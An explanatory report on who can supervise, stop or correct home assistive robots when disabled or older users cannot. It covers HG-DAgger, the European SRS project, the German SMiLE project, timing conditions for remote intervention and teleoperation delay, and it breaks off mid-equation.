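# Caregivers and remote operators as stand-in supervisors for home assistive robots

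## Who can step in when the user cannot

A home assistive robot does physical tasks at home for a disabled or older person, such as fetching a cup, spooning food or picking clothes off the floor. Some are arms mounted on a wheelchair, bedside table or wheeled base, and a few are humanoids. Research on them has grown severalfold in a decade. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023) reviewed 87 papers with user studies, most of them about people with motor impairments, people with little or no sight, and older people. Home assistive robots still fail often, and the user (the person the robot assists) frequently can't put things right. A stand-in supervisor is anyone else whose job is to notice the failure and then stop, correct or control the robot.

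A man with quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) might, for example, have a robot arm on a table beside his bed. His morning caregiver left at ten and the next comes at four. At eleven he asks for water. The arm grips the cup, swings it towards him and stops half a metre from his face. He sees at once that something has gone wrong. If the arm takes voice commands, he can say "stop" or "go on". He can't take the cup, push the arm aside or press the reset switch on its base, and nobody else is in the flat.

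### The supervisor's jobs

Supervision sounds like a single job, but the man in this scene can still do parts of it.

A user half a metre from the cup can notice when the robot fails to grasp it, and has a better view than any camera. Other users would miss the failure because they are asleep, can't see the arm, or have dementia and don't know what it was supposed to do. The robot's own software misses failures too. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026), a proposal for building robots around general-purpose AI models, gives the example of a grasping routine that reports success while the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf.

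He may be able to stop the robot. Stopping it takes speed but little knowledge, and one spoken word or one button is enough. It is also the job designers most easily mistake for the whole of supervision.

A user who can't move depends almost completely on other people to get a stuck robot working again. Somebody has to work out why the arm halted, then back it off, free a snagged cable, restart the software, or take the cup and hold it to the user's lips. That person must understand the scene and be able to act, either by hand or through a set of controls. This is the slowest of the supervisor's jobs.

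The last job is to approve a risky step before anything has gone wrong, such as bringing a hot drink to someone's mouth. This takes judgement, and it can usually wait. The man has a strong claim to do it himself, since he is the one who could be burned. So a user who can't physically intervene may still supervise a good deal, and a scheme that hands every job to someone else also takes away the ones he can still do.

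### The human that robot learning assumes

Many methods for training robots depend on a person who can do all of these jobs at once. One example is HG-DAgger (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), which was designed for imitation learning, in which a robot learns by copying a human expert. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, the robot trains on recordings of the expert. Its small errors then lead it into situations the recordings never covered, where it makes larger ones. An earlier method, DAgger, addressed this by having the expert supply corrections while the half-trained robot was partly in control. At each instant, a weighted random choice decided whether the robot carried out its own action or the expert's. Human experts do badly under that arrangement because the controls seem to lag and respond only some of the time.

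HG-DAgger gives the decision to the expert ("HG" stands for human-gated). The learning policy runs until the expert sees it enter an unsafe situation. The expert then takes over completely, steers back to safety and returns control. The system records training data only during these recoveries. In simplified symbols, the action $a$ that the machine carries out at any moment of training is

$$a = g\,h + (1-g)\,r$$

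where $h$ is the action that the human chooses on seeing the full situation, and $r$ is the action that the learner chooses from the part of it that the robot's sensors pick up. The gate $g$ equals 1 whenever the human judges the situation to be outside the set of safe ones, and 0 otherwise.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles, first in simulation and then with a real car among simulated obstacles. The car learned faster and more steadily than it did with the two older methods. The expert took control by turning a steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button, and a separate safety driver monitored the car throughout. They note in a footnote that the method does not suit settings where the expert "cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations".

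The man with the cup can judge the situation perfectly well, so $g$ goes to 1 in the equation. But he has no way to take control of the robot, so nothing contributes to the $h$ term.

The method needs a human only during training, after which the policy acts alone. Kelly and colleagues also had their system estimate its own uncertainty from the disagreement within a group of neural networks, and set a threshold based on the moments when the expert had intervened. They suggested that a later system could switch to a more cautious controller once uncertainty passed that threshold, which would be some help to a user who is alone. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has the robot, rather than the human, decide when to call for help, within a fixed budget of interventions. The supervisor no longer has to watch all the time, but someone must still be available to answer.

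User studies make the same assumption, though less visibly. Half of the 87 papers in the review by Nanavati and colleagues involved no participants with disabilities, and most of the studies that evaluated a finished design used only people without disabilities. About a dozen papers tested a whole system in the setting where people would use it. A student in a laboratory who doesn't like where the robot arm is going leans back or pushes it away, probably without thinking of this as an intervention. The results then reflect the student's ability to intervene as well as the robot's performance.

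### Three candidates

A paid caregiver who is in the home for part of the day is one person who could supervise the robot when the user cannot. The caregiver can help physically and knows how to move and feed the user safely, but may know nothing about robots and is available only during their shift.

An informal caregiver, a relative or friend who gives care without pay, can also step in. Some may be close by, such as a partner who sleeps in the next room, but others may be hard to reach, such as a daughter at work across town with her phone on silent. Relatives know the user and the flat, but one reason for having the robot is to relieve them. Tyler Schrenk, a disabled man whom Nanavati and colleagues quote at the start of their review, hoped that such robots "would decrease the workload on family members". Relatives who have to stay on call for the robot take on some of that workload again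 in another form.

The remaining candidate is a remote operator, who controls the robot from another place over a network and usually works for its maker. Operators know the robot well but know little about the home. 1X plans to let owners of its humanoid NEO schedule remote expert supervision for unfamiliar or complicated chores, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Scheduling works for chores the owner knows will be difficult, but not for unexpected failures, such as the robot stopping at eleven in the morning while carrying a cup.

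In an emergency, where the supervisor is matters more than who employs them. Someone in the room can act without using the robot, for example by taking the cup, wiping up the spill, shifting the user's weight or pulling out the plug. A remote operator has to rely on the cameras and motors of the robot that has just failed. If the fault is in the arm or the network connection, the operator can only phone someone closer. A relative supervising through a phone app has the same limitation and lacks the operator's training.

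### The timing condition

A stand-in supervisor is of use only if help comes before the harm does:

time to notice + time to reach a supervisor + time to understand the scene + time to act < time to harm

Time to harm runs from the start of the failure to the moment it injures someone or does lasting damage. The terms on the left add up, so an excellent value for one can't make up for a bad value for another. If nobody notices the failure, the sum has no upper limit, however good the operators are. The time to act includes any network delay, which matters little for a single stop command and much more for steering a robot arm near someone's face.

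Suppose the man notices the stuck cup immediately and calls his sister by voice. She needs forty minutes to get there and a few seconds each to see what has happened and take the cup, so the problem is resolved in about three quarters of an hour. The delay would take several hours to cause harm, provided the water is cool, the gripper keeps its hold and he doesn't need the drink for his medicine. Even waiting for the four o'clock caregiver would be unpleasant rather than dangerous.

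If the same arm instead fails by pressing down on his chest, the time to harm may be five seconds. If an alert goes out after two seconds and an operator picks it up in fifteen, studies the picture for five and sends the command in one, the response takes twenty-three seconds. Even if the operator picked up instantly, it would take eight. A caregiver in the kitchen would have to hear him, if he has the breath to call, and cross the flat. Only a person already watching with a hand on the control could act in time, and no household can keep someone there all day.

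The condition also defines a coverage gap as a period when the robot may act but no stand-in supervisor would respond in time. Whether a given hour is a gap depends on what the robot is doing. From ten to four, for example, coverage is just adequate for carrying a cup of water but inadequate for any task that puts the robot's arm against the man's body. Identifying gaps therefore requires a list of the robot's tasks as well as a timetable of who is at home.

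We can satisfy the inequality by shortening the left side, with better alarms, nearer helpers and quicker controls, or by lengthening the right side. Only the second is realistic for fast failures. It requires a safe waiting state, which is a posture or condition the robot can hold without risk until help arrives. If the robot can reach that state by itself within a second or so, the helper has hours rather than seconds to respond, so the sister across town is an adequate stand-in.

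The architecture in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* includes a fast event monitor that tracks the user, the robot's body and the surroundings. Under preset rules, the monitor can slow or stop a motion without waiting for the large AI model that plans the task. Before the robot begins a conflicting action, the software must confirm that the old one has stopped and that the body is in "a suitable holding state". The architecture is a design proposal, so it doesn't show how reliably such a monitor would catch an arm pressing on a chest.

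Choosing a safe state for a robot to wait in is hard because it depends on the task. An arm holding a full cup of tea above someone's lap should freeze, because going slack could spill the tea. An arm pressing on someone's chest should back off or go slack, because it would keep pressing if it froze. A humanoid has to keep its balance even to stand still, and its battery runs down while it does. A designer therefore needs a safe waiting state for each task, and probably for each stage of a task, which a single stop button can't provide.

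A second AI model could take over some of the monitoring. Anthropic, an AI company, has tested general-purpose models as supervisors of policies that turn camera images and instructions into arm movements. Newer models are better at recognising that a proposed action will fail. Overall, the supervised system still performed somewhat worse than the policy alone, but the best supervisors closed most of that gap and improved results on tasks the policy could not do by itself. These results concern manipulation and do not show whether a supervisor could protect a person under the arm.

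### How often robots fail in 2026

Stand-in supervisors matter mostly because home robots often fail. The most widely repeated failure rate for 2026 is about 88%. It comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of "real household tasks". Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, traces the number to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 household activities, where the top team fully completed 12.4% of tasks.

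BEHAVIOR-1K tests a virtual robot on virtual chores in virtual houses, so the word "real" is misleading. The index compares the 12% with 89.4% on RLBench and presents the difference as a gap between tidy laboratories and messy homes. Both benchmarks are simulated, so the comparison can't show that. It more likely shows that long chores with many steps are much harder than short ones. The 88% failure rate is decent evidence about long chores, but it doesn't measure how often robots fail in people's homes.

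The best recent data on robots in actual homes comes from a manufacturer. In September 2026 the American company Figure reported on tests of Helix 2.5, the model that controls its humanoids, in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The chores were tidying toys, folding towels and making beds. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes strict test rules. Figure had collected no data in those homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot. It had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket at no more than a minute each, or fold each towel within three minutes with the corners almost meeting. Partial success counted as failure, as did any run in which a human intervened for safety.

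The robot succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 9% for a version not pretrained on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. Kommersant columnist Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports 237 successes in 420 attempts, which leaves 183 failures, or about six per home. These are company figures that have not been independently peer reviewed, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. Market Business News reports that Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

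This is a strong result for a robot in an unfamiliar house, and much better than the 88% would suggest. It is less informative about supervision. A crooked towel and a run that somebody had to halt for safety each count as one failure, so the rate of dangerous failures can't be worked out from the 56%. The safety rule also assumes that someone is present who could intervene, as HG-DAgger did eight years earlier. A mistake in making an empty bed is also much less likely to hurt someone than a mistake in bringing a spoon to a person's mouth.

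The chores were also among the easier ones for current robots. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) had judged in February that laundry folding and tidying were the household tasks closest to real-world deployment, while others, including kitchen cleaning and cooking, were not close. They put warehouse picking above 99% reliability, in surroundings that a company can arrange around the robot. For homes, they suggest that a robot that succeeded at laundry and cleaning more than 90% of the time could open up a large consumer market. Most buyers could accept that rate because they would refold an occasional towel themselves. The man with the cup might use his robotic arm ten times a day, and at 90% reliability it would leave him stuck about once a day.

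## Relatives first and a call centre last in the European SRS project

If a robot arm gets stuck once a day, its designers have to decide who it calls first. The Multi-Role Shadow Robotic System for Independent Living (SRS), a research project that the European Union funded from February 2010 to April 2013, put relatives first and a 24-hour call centre last. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, the robot was meant to be the "shadow" of an absent son or daughter and help as if they lived in the house. *Design of the Human-Robot Interaction for a Semi-Autonomous Service Robot* (Mast, Burmester and colleagues, 2015) describes who could control the robot, with what device and in what order.

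SRS used Care-O-bot 3, a wheeled robot from a Fraunhofer research institute in Stuttgart. It has one arm with a three-finger gripper, cameras in a movable head and a tray for handing things over. The SRS team wrote software for the robot without changing its hardware. They intended it for frail older people who still live at home but have trouble with daily tasks. Most such people can tap a phone, and some could get up and take the cup themselves, so SRS is an easier case than that of the man with quadriplegia.

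### Three sets of controls

The resident has a smartphone with a short menu for starting a service, calling a helper, or placing an emergency call to a medically trained operator. Once she starts a service, the robot works alone. Mast and colleagues chose a touchscreen because it was much more reliable than speech or gestures at the time, and because she could carry it from room to room.

If the robot runs into a problem, it first tries to reach an informal caregiver, who has a tablet. The team had in mind relatives and friends who are willing to help but live elsewhere. Among Europeans over 70, 51% have their nearest child more than a kilometre away, and 16% more than 25 kilometres. The tablet shows the robot's position on a plan of the flat, next to a live picture from its camera. The relative can tap a spot on the plan to send the robot there, or have it pick up an object it recognises,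 but can't steer the arm directly. For a longer job, the relative drags blocks such as "Bring" and "Bottle" into a list.

When no relative is available, or the problem is too hard to solve with the tablet, the call goes to a 24-hour teleoperation centre. The team visited telecare and emergency-call centres and concluded that the existing staff could do the job after some training. Operators use a large screen, an ordinary mouse and a 3D mouse, which is a knob they push and twist to move the robot or its gripper. They can give simple orders such as "go to kitchen", which the software translates into small movements (SRS, 2012). Only these operators can drive the robot and its arm entirely by hand, which the design reserves for rare cases.

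The people with the most training therefore get the most control. A son using his tablet at work can do little damage, because the robot plans its own path and avoids obstacles. But on some calls, the relative will see what is wrong and lack the controls to fix it.

The project included the call centre partly to protect the relatives. Pigini, Facal and colleagues had earlier held focus groups with 59 people and collected questionnaires from 129. They found that relatives could act as remote operators, but that the project also had to consider the psychological burden and relatives' limited time. They concluded that in some cases the robot would help only if a professional centre could take over when relatives were unavailable.

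### A book on a crowded shelf

Suppose a woman in her eighties wants a book. She taps "Robot Services" and then "Bring objects", picks the book from a list and chooses where the robot should bring it. The robot drives to the shelf but fails to recognise the book, because its software has trouble picking out objects that sit inside other things.

Her daughter's tablet rings. They first speak by audio or video call, and the mother decides whether to give her daughter access to the robot. The call stays open while the daughter helps. She can move the robot to a better position and start the grasp again. If the robot still can't find the book, the daughter can't solve the problem from her tablet.

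The call then goes to the centre, where any free operator can take it. The operator also has to speak to the mother first and get her permission. A list on the operator's screen marks the step where the job failed. The operator uses the mouse to fit a box around the book in a 3D picture of the room, then uses the 3D mouse to place a virtual gripper where the real one should close. The arm on the screen turns green if it can reach that position, and red if it can't or would hit something.

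The robot now plans the movement and plays it as an animation, which the operator can view from several sides to check that the arm won't pass too close to a person or a vase. The operator then starts the real movement, watches it live and can interrupt it at any time. Once the gripper has the book, the robot takes over again and carries it to the woman.

Semi-autonomous control is most useful here. The operator points out the object and where to grip it, which the software could not work out, and the robot coordinates the joints of its arm. Because the operator approves a finished plan, a slow network mostly causes waiting. The delay does more harm if the operator has to interrupt the arm's movement, since the command arrives late.

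### Permission and its exceptions

The live call stops a helper from looking round the flat unannounced, but it takes time and depends on the resident being able to answer. In *Requirement specification of future remotely control service robot for home care (final)* (Garcia, Facal and colleagues, 2013), the resident had to authorise a remote operator in normal use but not in an emergency. The exception is sensible because an unconscious resident can't give permission. The robot couldn't detect an emergency by itself, so the resident who places the call or the person who answers it would have to decide what counts as one.

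Other parts of the permission scheme were unfinished. The project's test scenarios did not cover intruders, or authorised operators who connect without the resident's consent. If one operator replaced another during a session, the team relied on the resident to notice the new voice. The resident's phone showed whether software or a person was controlling the robot, but the robot itself did not, so a resident who had put the phone down might not know that a person was operating it.

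Calling relatives first also adds delay. Suppose the daughter's tablet rings unanswered for a minute, an operator picks up after thirty seconds, the conversation takes another thirty and the guided grasp takes three minutes. The book arrives five minutes late, which hardly matters, but nobody has control of the robot for the first two minutes. The emergency button shortens the wait by going straight to a trained operator, but the robot still has to make itself safe in fast failures, such as an arm pressing on someone's chest.

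The project's safety analysis starts from a similar principle. Garcia and colleagues state that a first failure, taken alone, must not create a hazard. If the first failure goes undetected, the analysts assume that a second follows after one complete use of the robot, such as one fetch, and this must not create a hazard either. Their list of things that could go wrong includes a lost connection, a remote helper's limited view and a change of control mode. They score the risk of each failure as

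$$R = S \times P$$

where $S$ is severity, from 1 (little or no potential for injury) to 4 (potential for death), and $P$ is probability, from 1 (perhaps once in the system's lifetime) to 5 (several times in one fetch). A score above 6 is unacceptable. So is any failure with $S = 4$, however rare.

A failure that could seriously injure someone has $S = 3$. If it may happen once in ten fetches, $P = 3$ and the score is 9, so the designers have to change something. At once in a hundred fetches, $P = 2$ and the score is 6, so they only have to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. The man with the cup uses his arm ten times a day, so a failure at that rate could happen every ten days. That is a lenient limit for a machine working beside someone who can't move away. Garcia and colleagues set out the method and left the completed scores to another report.

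### What people wanted and what the robot could do

In *The Proof of Concept of a Shadow Robotic System for Independent Living*, Pigini, Facal and colleagues interviewed 63 people about the idea before the main development work began. The group included 30 frail older people, with an average age of 83, and 23 relatives in Italy, Spain and Germany, as well as five therapists in Italy and five call-centre staff in Germany. Everyone saw sketches of the robot in everyday situations and rated each task from 1 to 5, with 5 the most favourable.

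The table sets their ratings beside the abilities of the finished prototype, as Garcia and colleagues assessed it in 2013.

| Task | Average rating | Standard deviation | The prototype in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the situation | 4.6 | 0.81 | Not achieved |
| Helping in an emergency | 4.5 | 0.80 | Could connect an operator, but only if the resident placed the call |
| Help with standing up | 3.8 | 1.29 | Could not support a person's weight |
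| Fetching and carrying | 3.6 | 1.40 | Fairly good with objects it knew |
| Preparing food | 2.4 | 1.43 | Not among the three services the project focused on |

The robot was best at a task that people rated only moderately, and it couldn't do the monitoring they wanted most. Without monitoring, the chain of calls may never start. The robot can call the daughter when it notices that it has failed to grasp a book, but nobody gets a call if the woman falls in the bathroom while her phone is in the kitchen.

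Respondents disagreed considerably about the middle two tasks. With 63 respondents and a standard deviation of 1.3 or 1.4, each average has a standard error of nearly 0.2, so the gap between standing up and fetching is too small to mean much. Many liked the idea of help with standing up but feared an accident, and one older person doubted they would be strong enough to rise from the floor by holding the robot's handle. The therapists thought a purpose-built aid would help people stand up better than the robot would. Several people regarded cooking as a hobby or a social occasion and didn't want to give it up. They saw little use in a robot that only heated food in the microwave.

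The therapists also thought fetching might be more useful to people with visual impairments and wheelchair users of any age than to the frail older people in the survey. If so, 3.6 is probably too low an estimate of its value to someone who can't reach anything.

### Relatives, strangers and privacy

The older people surveyed preferred their relatives or usual informal caregivers as remote helpers. They accepted a 24-hour centre as a last resort, because they knew their relatives might be unavailable in an emergency. Most relatives and call-centre staff could imagine operating the robot. The relatives wanted a portable device, which they rated 4.6, and some worried that teaching the robot new objects would be demanding.

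The call-centre staff already used several screens at once, and many had trained as nurses or doctors' assistants. They thought a camera would help them judge an emergency, for example by showing whether a caller was bleeding or having a seizure. They also warned that older people might dislike strangers watching them. Pigini and colleagues found that only a few of the older people shared this worry. Most cared more about being in contact with someone who could help.

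The project also used the earlier questionnaires to study which people worried about privacy. Garcia and colleagues fitted a regression model, which estimates how well a set of characteristics predicts an answer. The best predictors were the person's country, their psychological state, their general view of technology and the help they expected from it with social life and mobility. Together they accounted for 40% of the variation in the answers. The model could also have included whether someone was an older person, a relative or a professional, but the fitting procedure didn't select it. So the staff's greater concern may have had more to do with their attitudes to technology than with their job.

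Interviews in people's homes make it less certain that they would accept a call centre. Garcia and colleagues summarise the SRS researchers' visits to 15 households. One couple, aged 82 and 84 with five sons, wanted relatives to manage the robot and no outsider to control it, not even a telecare service. Another couple also disliked the idea of an external service and worried about the cost. After the visits, the project listed the preference for no outside operators as a high-importance requirement.

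These findings don't necessarily conflict. The survey asked people to imagine an emergency with no relative available, when almost any help is welcome. Participants at home were thinking about a stranger moving a machine around their rooms on an ordinary day. Disliking a stranger at the controls is also different from worrying about who sees the camera images. Fifteen households are too few to tell how common the objection is, but people would find it much harder to tolerate a design that needs the call centre every day than one that needs it twice a year.

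A more basic limit of the survey is that people were judging sketches. In one, 84-year-old Elisabeth Baker wakes up too dizzy to fetch her medicine. She sends a request, and her son sees it at work, starts a remote session and immediately sends the robot to the kitchen for her pills and a glass of water. Nobody in the survey had waited for a real robot to do this, or had one try to reach a relative who was in a meeting.

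### Why relatives stopped driving by video

The project then tested the controls themselves. In three rounds, 31 informal caregivers with an average age of 49 tried the relatives' tablet, first with a simulated robot and later with a real one in real apartments. Mast and colleagues found 66 usability problems of varying severity and designed a solution for each. These were faults in the design, so their number is not a failure rate.

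Collisions in an early version changed how the whole system worked. That version let relatives drive the robot directly, with buttons laid over the video from its camera. The robot often hit walls and other obstacles because the camera's narrow view left out much of what lay beside the robot, and network delay meant the picture was already slightly old when it arrived. Even a relative who steered carefully could hit a door frame outside the camera's view.

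The team made the floor plan the main way to move the robot. The relative taps a destination and confirms it, and the robot plans a route, draws it on the plan and drives there while avoiding obstacles. She can adjust its final position by dragging or turning it on the plan. She can still watch the video, but the robot now uses its laser scanners to get past the door frame. This especially suits relatives, since someone who helps once a month never gets enough practice to drive well through a camera.

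Four tests of the older people's phone with 34 people found 41 problems. In the first version, when the robot couldn't find an object, it sent the user a picture and asked her to point out the object. Mast and colleagues report that people questioned why this was necessary, because they strongly expected an intelligent robot to recognise things by itself. The team removed the function and left the task to relatives and operators.

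That made the phone simpler, but it also meant calling someone else about a problem the resident could have solved with one tap. She may be sitting two metres from the shelf and know which book she wants. The man with the cup, alone until four o'clock, might be glad to point at something himself if he could do it by voice or eye movement. An optional version would have suited both of them.

### The operator's 3D map

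Operators had the hardest tasks, and 76 people helped test their workstation. An early version split the main part of the screen into four views of different sensor data. A test with seven telemedical assistants revealed 18 problems, and the team then replaced the four views with a single 3D scene that the operator could turn and zoom.

As the robot drives around, it builds a 3D model of the flat with a depth camera and an ordinary camera. The part in front of the cameras is live, and the rest shows what they recorded earlier. The operator can therefore see a shelf behind the robot, but the model may be wrong if somebody has moved a chair since the cameras last recorded that area.

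Mast and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 27 participants to find out whether the model helped. They used a real living room, bedroom and kitchen with more than 80 pieces of furniture and household objects. Participants had to search for an object, for example, or get the robot through a narrow passage. The experiment compared three displays:

- a control version with no 3D map
- a geometric map, in which software reduces the camera's measurements to flat surfaces and simple shapes
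- a voxel map, which divides the space into small cells and estimates whether something occupies each one.

In many settings the 3D maps helped people understand the robot's surroundings better and navigate with less uncertainty. They were especially helpful where furniture stuck out at a height that was no longer in the cameras' view. People performed best overall with the voxel map. The geometric map needs less network capacity, so Mast and colleagues suggest it may be the better choice when small details don't matter. Their chapter reports these results without numbers, so a designer can use it to rank the displays but not to estimate how many collisions a map would prevent.

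The workstation also had an optional stereoscopic display, with glasses that give each eye a slightly different picture so that the operator can judge depth when reaching for an object. Mast and colleagues studied the display and the semi-autonomous grasping method in a separate experiment, and were still analysing the results when the chapter appeared. The results of the map experiment can't be used instead, because driving a base through a room and closing a gripper around a glass require different judgements of distance.

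In the later studies, participants completed nearly all of their driving and grasping tasks and differed mainly in how long they took. Many of the requests Garcia and colleagues collected from workstation trials were about speed and attention. People wanted quicker responses and a progress bar to show whether the robot was working or stuck. They also wanted to be able to do something else while the robot was busy. In the first trials, people had asked for a bigger stop button close to the controls.

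### Short visits to real flats

SRS left the laboratory only for short tests. One put the whole system into a real home to find technical problems and get residents' first reactions. In *Validation of the concept, testing site preparation and protocol development*, Pigini, Facal and colleagues (2011) planned two days in a private home near Stuttgart, with two older people and two informal caregivers. A test of that size is too small to establish how often things go wrong, though it can reveal problems such as a robot not fitting through a door.

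The robot had difficulty fitting through doors. After the home tests, Garcia and colleagues called for a smaller robot that could move between rooms in homes with narrow passages. They also wanted it to recognise objects more reliably despite changes in lighting and position, run more quietly, and return to its charger before the battery ran out. Relatives needed more help judging the robot's location and its distance from objects.

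The earlier home visits had pointed to the same problem with space. About half of the 15 homes had no adaptations and were full of furniture or carpets that the residents did not intend to remove. One had a gap only 57 centimetres wide. If the robot got wedged there, somebody might have to come and move the furniture.

In a separate set of interviews, three women in their sixties, frail but still managing on their own, said they wouldn't use the system. One called it "very big and fearsome". Another said she would hire a maid if she had the money, but would use the robot if she were alone and confined to bed. Her answer suggests that people who can still do things for themselves are a poor guide to what someone confined to bed would accept.

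Hewlett-Packard and other industrial partners were to develop the final version of SRS for a worldwide market, according to CORDIS. Two years after the funding ended, Mast and colleagues mentioned no product. They offered the three sets of controls as a model for similar robots and suggested a long-term study in people's apartments as a next step. Without such a study, the project could not establish how often relatives would leave calls on the tablet unanswered, or whether they would still answer willingly after a year.

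## Remote control under delay in the German SMiLE project

The German Aerospace Center (DLR), which develops space robots at Oberpfaffenhofen near Munich, began its SMiLE series of care-robot projects in April 2016, three years after SRS ended. Much as in SRS, users operate the robot themselves if they can, relatives help from a phone or tablet, and professionals can take over from a control centre. SMiLE adds a robot for people who can hardly move, and a control station that lets the operator feel what the robot touches. This force feedback makes delay a harder problem, because delayed video misleads the operator, while delayed forces can make the robot shake.

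### Two robots and a control station

EDAN is an electric wheelchair with a robot arm and hand. The user steers it with a joystick or, if they can't hold one, with muscle signals that sensors pick up from the skin. According to DLR's *SMiLE2gether*, which describes the 2019–2024 project, people who are nearly paralysed can use it to open a door and drive through, press a lift button or serve themselves a drink. It would suit the man with the cup much better than the SRS robot, provided one of his muscles still gives a usable signal.

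Rollin' Justin is a two-armed humanoid on a wheeled base, meant for older people with moderate mobility problems and for fetching and carrying in care homes. DLR's *Pflege und Alter*, a German brochure on the projects, explains how relatives would operate it. They would use a tablet to choose from the tasks Justin can do in its present surroundings, such as grasping a particular object or driving somewhere. They could also play a board game with the user through the robot.

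People with medical or technical training would staff the control centre. A care worker there uses HUG, a station with two robot arms that she moves by hand. HUG measures her movements and sends them to the distant robot as commands. Its motors also push back on her hands with the forces the robot senses, so she feels the resistance when Justin leans on a table. She can switch from Justin to EDAN without changing equipment, and she can drive the base as well as the arms. EDAN's base is a wheelchair with the user sitting in it.

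### Demonstrations in Bavaria and from orbit

Vogel, Leidner and colleagues (2020), in *An Ecosystem for Heterogeneous Robotic Assistants in Caregiving*, implemented the core functions on prototypes and ran example scenarios to show the approach was feasible. DLR's *Robots as care assistants for the elderly*, about a public presentation in May 2018, says the researchers worked in the laboratory and in reconstructions of hospital rooms and accessible flats.

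DLR's video *The SMiLE Control Center for Robotic Tele-Healthcare Assistance* presents a care assistant controlling robots "distributed over Bavaria", but its description doesn't state the distances or the delay. Astronauts on the International Space Station had already used the same methods to operate robots at Oberpfaffenhofen, which is good evidence that the methods can work over a long link. But the astronauts had trained for their experiments, and no disabled person depended on the robots.

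DLR's accounts also differ on whether the control centre was a working service. In the 2018 text, users can already call on it, but *SMiLE2gether* calls it "the vision", and DLR's *Robots for people in need of care* (2022) says that trained caregivers "would be able to" help. Most likely, remote control worked in demonstrations and nobody staffed a centre for real households. None of these accounts describes a person living with Justin or EDAN while a centre answered their calls.

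DLR's *SMiLE-AI*, which presents a follow-on project running until 2029, reports that long-term use in everyday surroundings currently fails, mainly because the robots cope badly with uncertainty and new situations and so need considerable technical support. The new project aims to make such use possible. SMiLE has no figures on how often a household would need the centre, or on how well HUG would work over a family's broadband.

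### Where the delay comes from

Before the care worker can react, the robot's camera has to capture a frame, software has to compress it, the network has to carry it, and her computer has to decode and display it. When she moves in response, HUG measures the movement, the network carries the command, the robot's controller smooths it, and the motors start moving the arm. *Round-trip delay* is the total time these steps take in both directions, not counting her thinking time.

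The network may account for only a small part of the delay. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test in which a car was driven remotely over a link between two Hungarian cities. The network round trip took about 30 milliseconds (ms), and the total delay, including software and actuators, was about 120 ms. That test used a 5G campus network, whereas a home robot would probably share Wi-Fi with other devices, such as a television.

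*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) recommends timing the whole path from the operator's command to the robot's movement, because smoothing, motor response and video can add more delay than computation. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) measured several stages separately, including camera-to-screen delay and steering lag. An engineer can use separate measurements to decide whether to replace the camera or the internet provider.

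An average delay can hide occasional long ones. If a robot gets 50 commands a second, and 99 in every 100 take 100 ms while the other takes one second, the average delay is only 109 ms, but a badly late command arrives every two seconds. An operator can learn to allow for a steady delay, but not for one that changes without warning, which engineers call jitter. Software can hide jitter by holding back the faster commands, but then every command is as late as the slowest.

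*TEAR* (2026) varied delay and message loss separately in simulated trials with an orange. Longer delays mostly made successful attempts slower. Moderate message loss had little effect on the success rate, but severe loss reduced it because missing updates could leave the robot acting on old or incomplete commands. According to *TeleSim* (2025), most public datasets on remote control assume an ideal network, so tests based on them are likely to overstate how well a system would work in a home.

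### How far an arm travels before a remote stop

For a remote stop, the distance the arm covers before the command takes effect is

$$d = v\,(t_{\text{delay}} + t_{\text{reaction}})$$

where $v$ is the arm's speed. With a round-trip delay of 0.3 seconds and a human reaction time of 0.7 seconds, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 25 cm. At 0.05 metres per second it travels 5 cm. Braking adds a little more in both cases.

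Suppose the man's robot arm is bringing the cup at the faster speed and fails to slow down. If the operator sees the problem when the cup is half a metre from his face, it stops 25 cm short. If the fault begins at 20 cm, the cup hits him before her command arrives. Even with a perfect network, the cup would travel 17.5 cm during her reaction time.

Speed is easier to change. To stop within 2 cm under the same conditions, the arm must move at no more than 2 cm per second, which means it would take 25 seconds to cover the half-metre to his mouth. That is tedious but possible if the arm slows down only for the last few centimetres. The wheelchair is harder because at 0.8 metres per second, a gentle walking pace, EDAN would carry its user 80 cm before a remote stop took effect.

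All these figures assume that the operator is already watching, and that the man doesn't first have to wait for a free one.

The robot itself has to handle any hazard that can injure someone within a second or two. It has to limit its speed and force near a person, notice unexpected contact, release a trapped hand, and keep the wheelchair away from stairs. DLR's lightweight arms give EDAN and Justin a useful starting point. Torque sensors in the joints measure how hard an arm is pushing, so it can detect a collision and give way. The remote operator can handle failures that don't get worse while the robot waits, such as a cup it doesn't recognise or a jammed drawer.

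The user may also be quicker than the operator. If EDAN's user tenses a muscle to stop the chair, the signal doesn't have to cross a network. That stop should keep working while a remote operator has the controls.

### Move and wait

Engineers were studying delayed control long before wheelchairs had robot arms, because they expected to operate machines in space. In the 1960s, Ferrell had people use a simple remote manipulator that could move in two directions and grasp. They could still work accurately under delay by making a short movement without feedback, waiting to see the result, and then making the next one.

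In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) repeated the idea with an arm that could move and turn in every direction. Three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg, each at an easy and a difficult scale. Each student did every version ten times with normal video and ten times with video delayed by 3.5 seconds, for a total of 360 trials. Black produced the delay by running one tape through two recorders set 26.25 inches apart.

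Nobody told the students how to cope, and all of them adopted move-and-wait. Delay did most harm in the parts of a task that needed precision, because these took many small moves with a pause after each. Black also confirmed Ferrell's finding that time under delay rises in a straight line with the number of waits. In simplified form,

$$T = T_0 + N d$$

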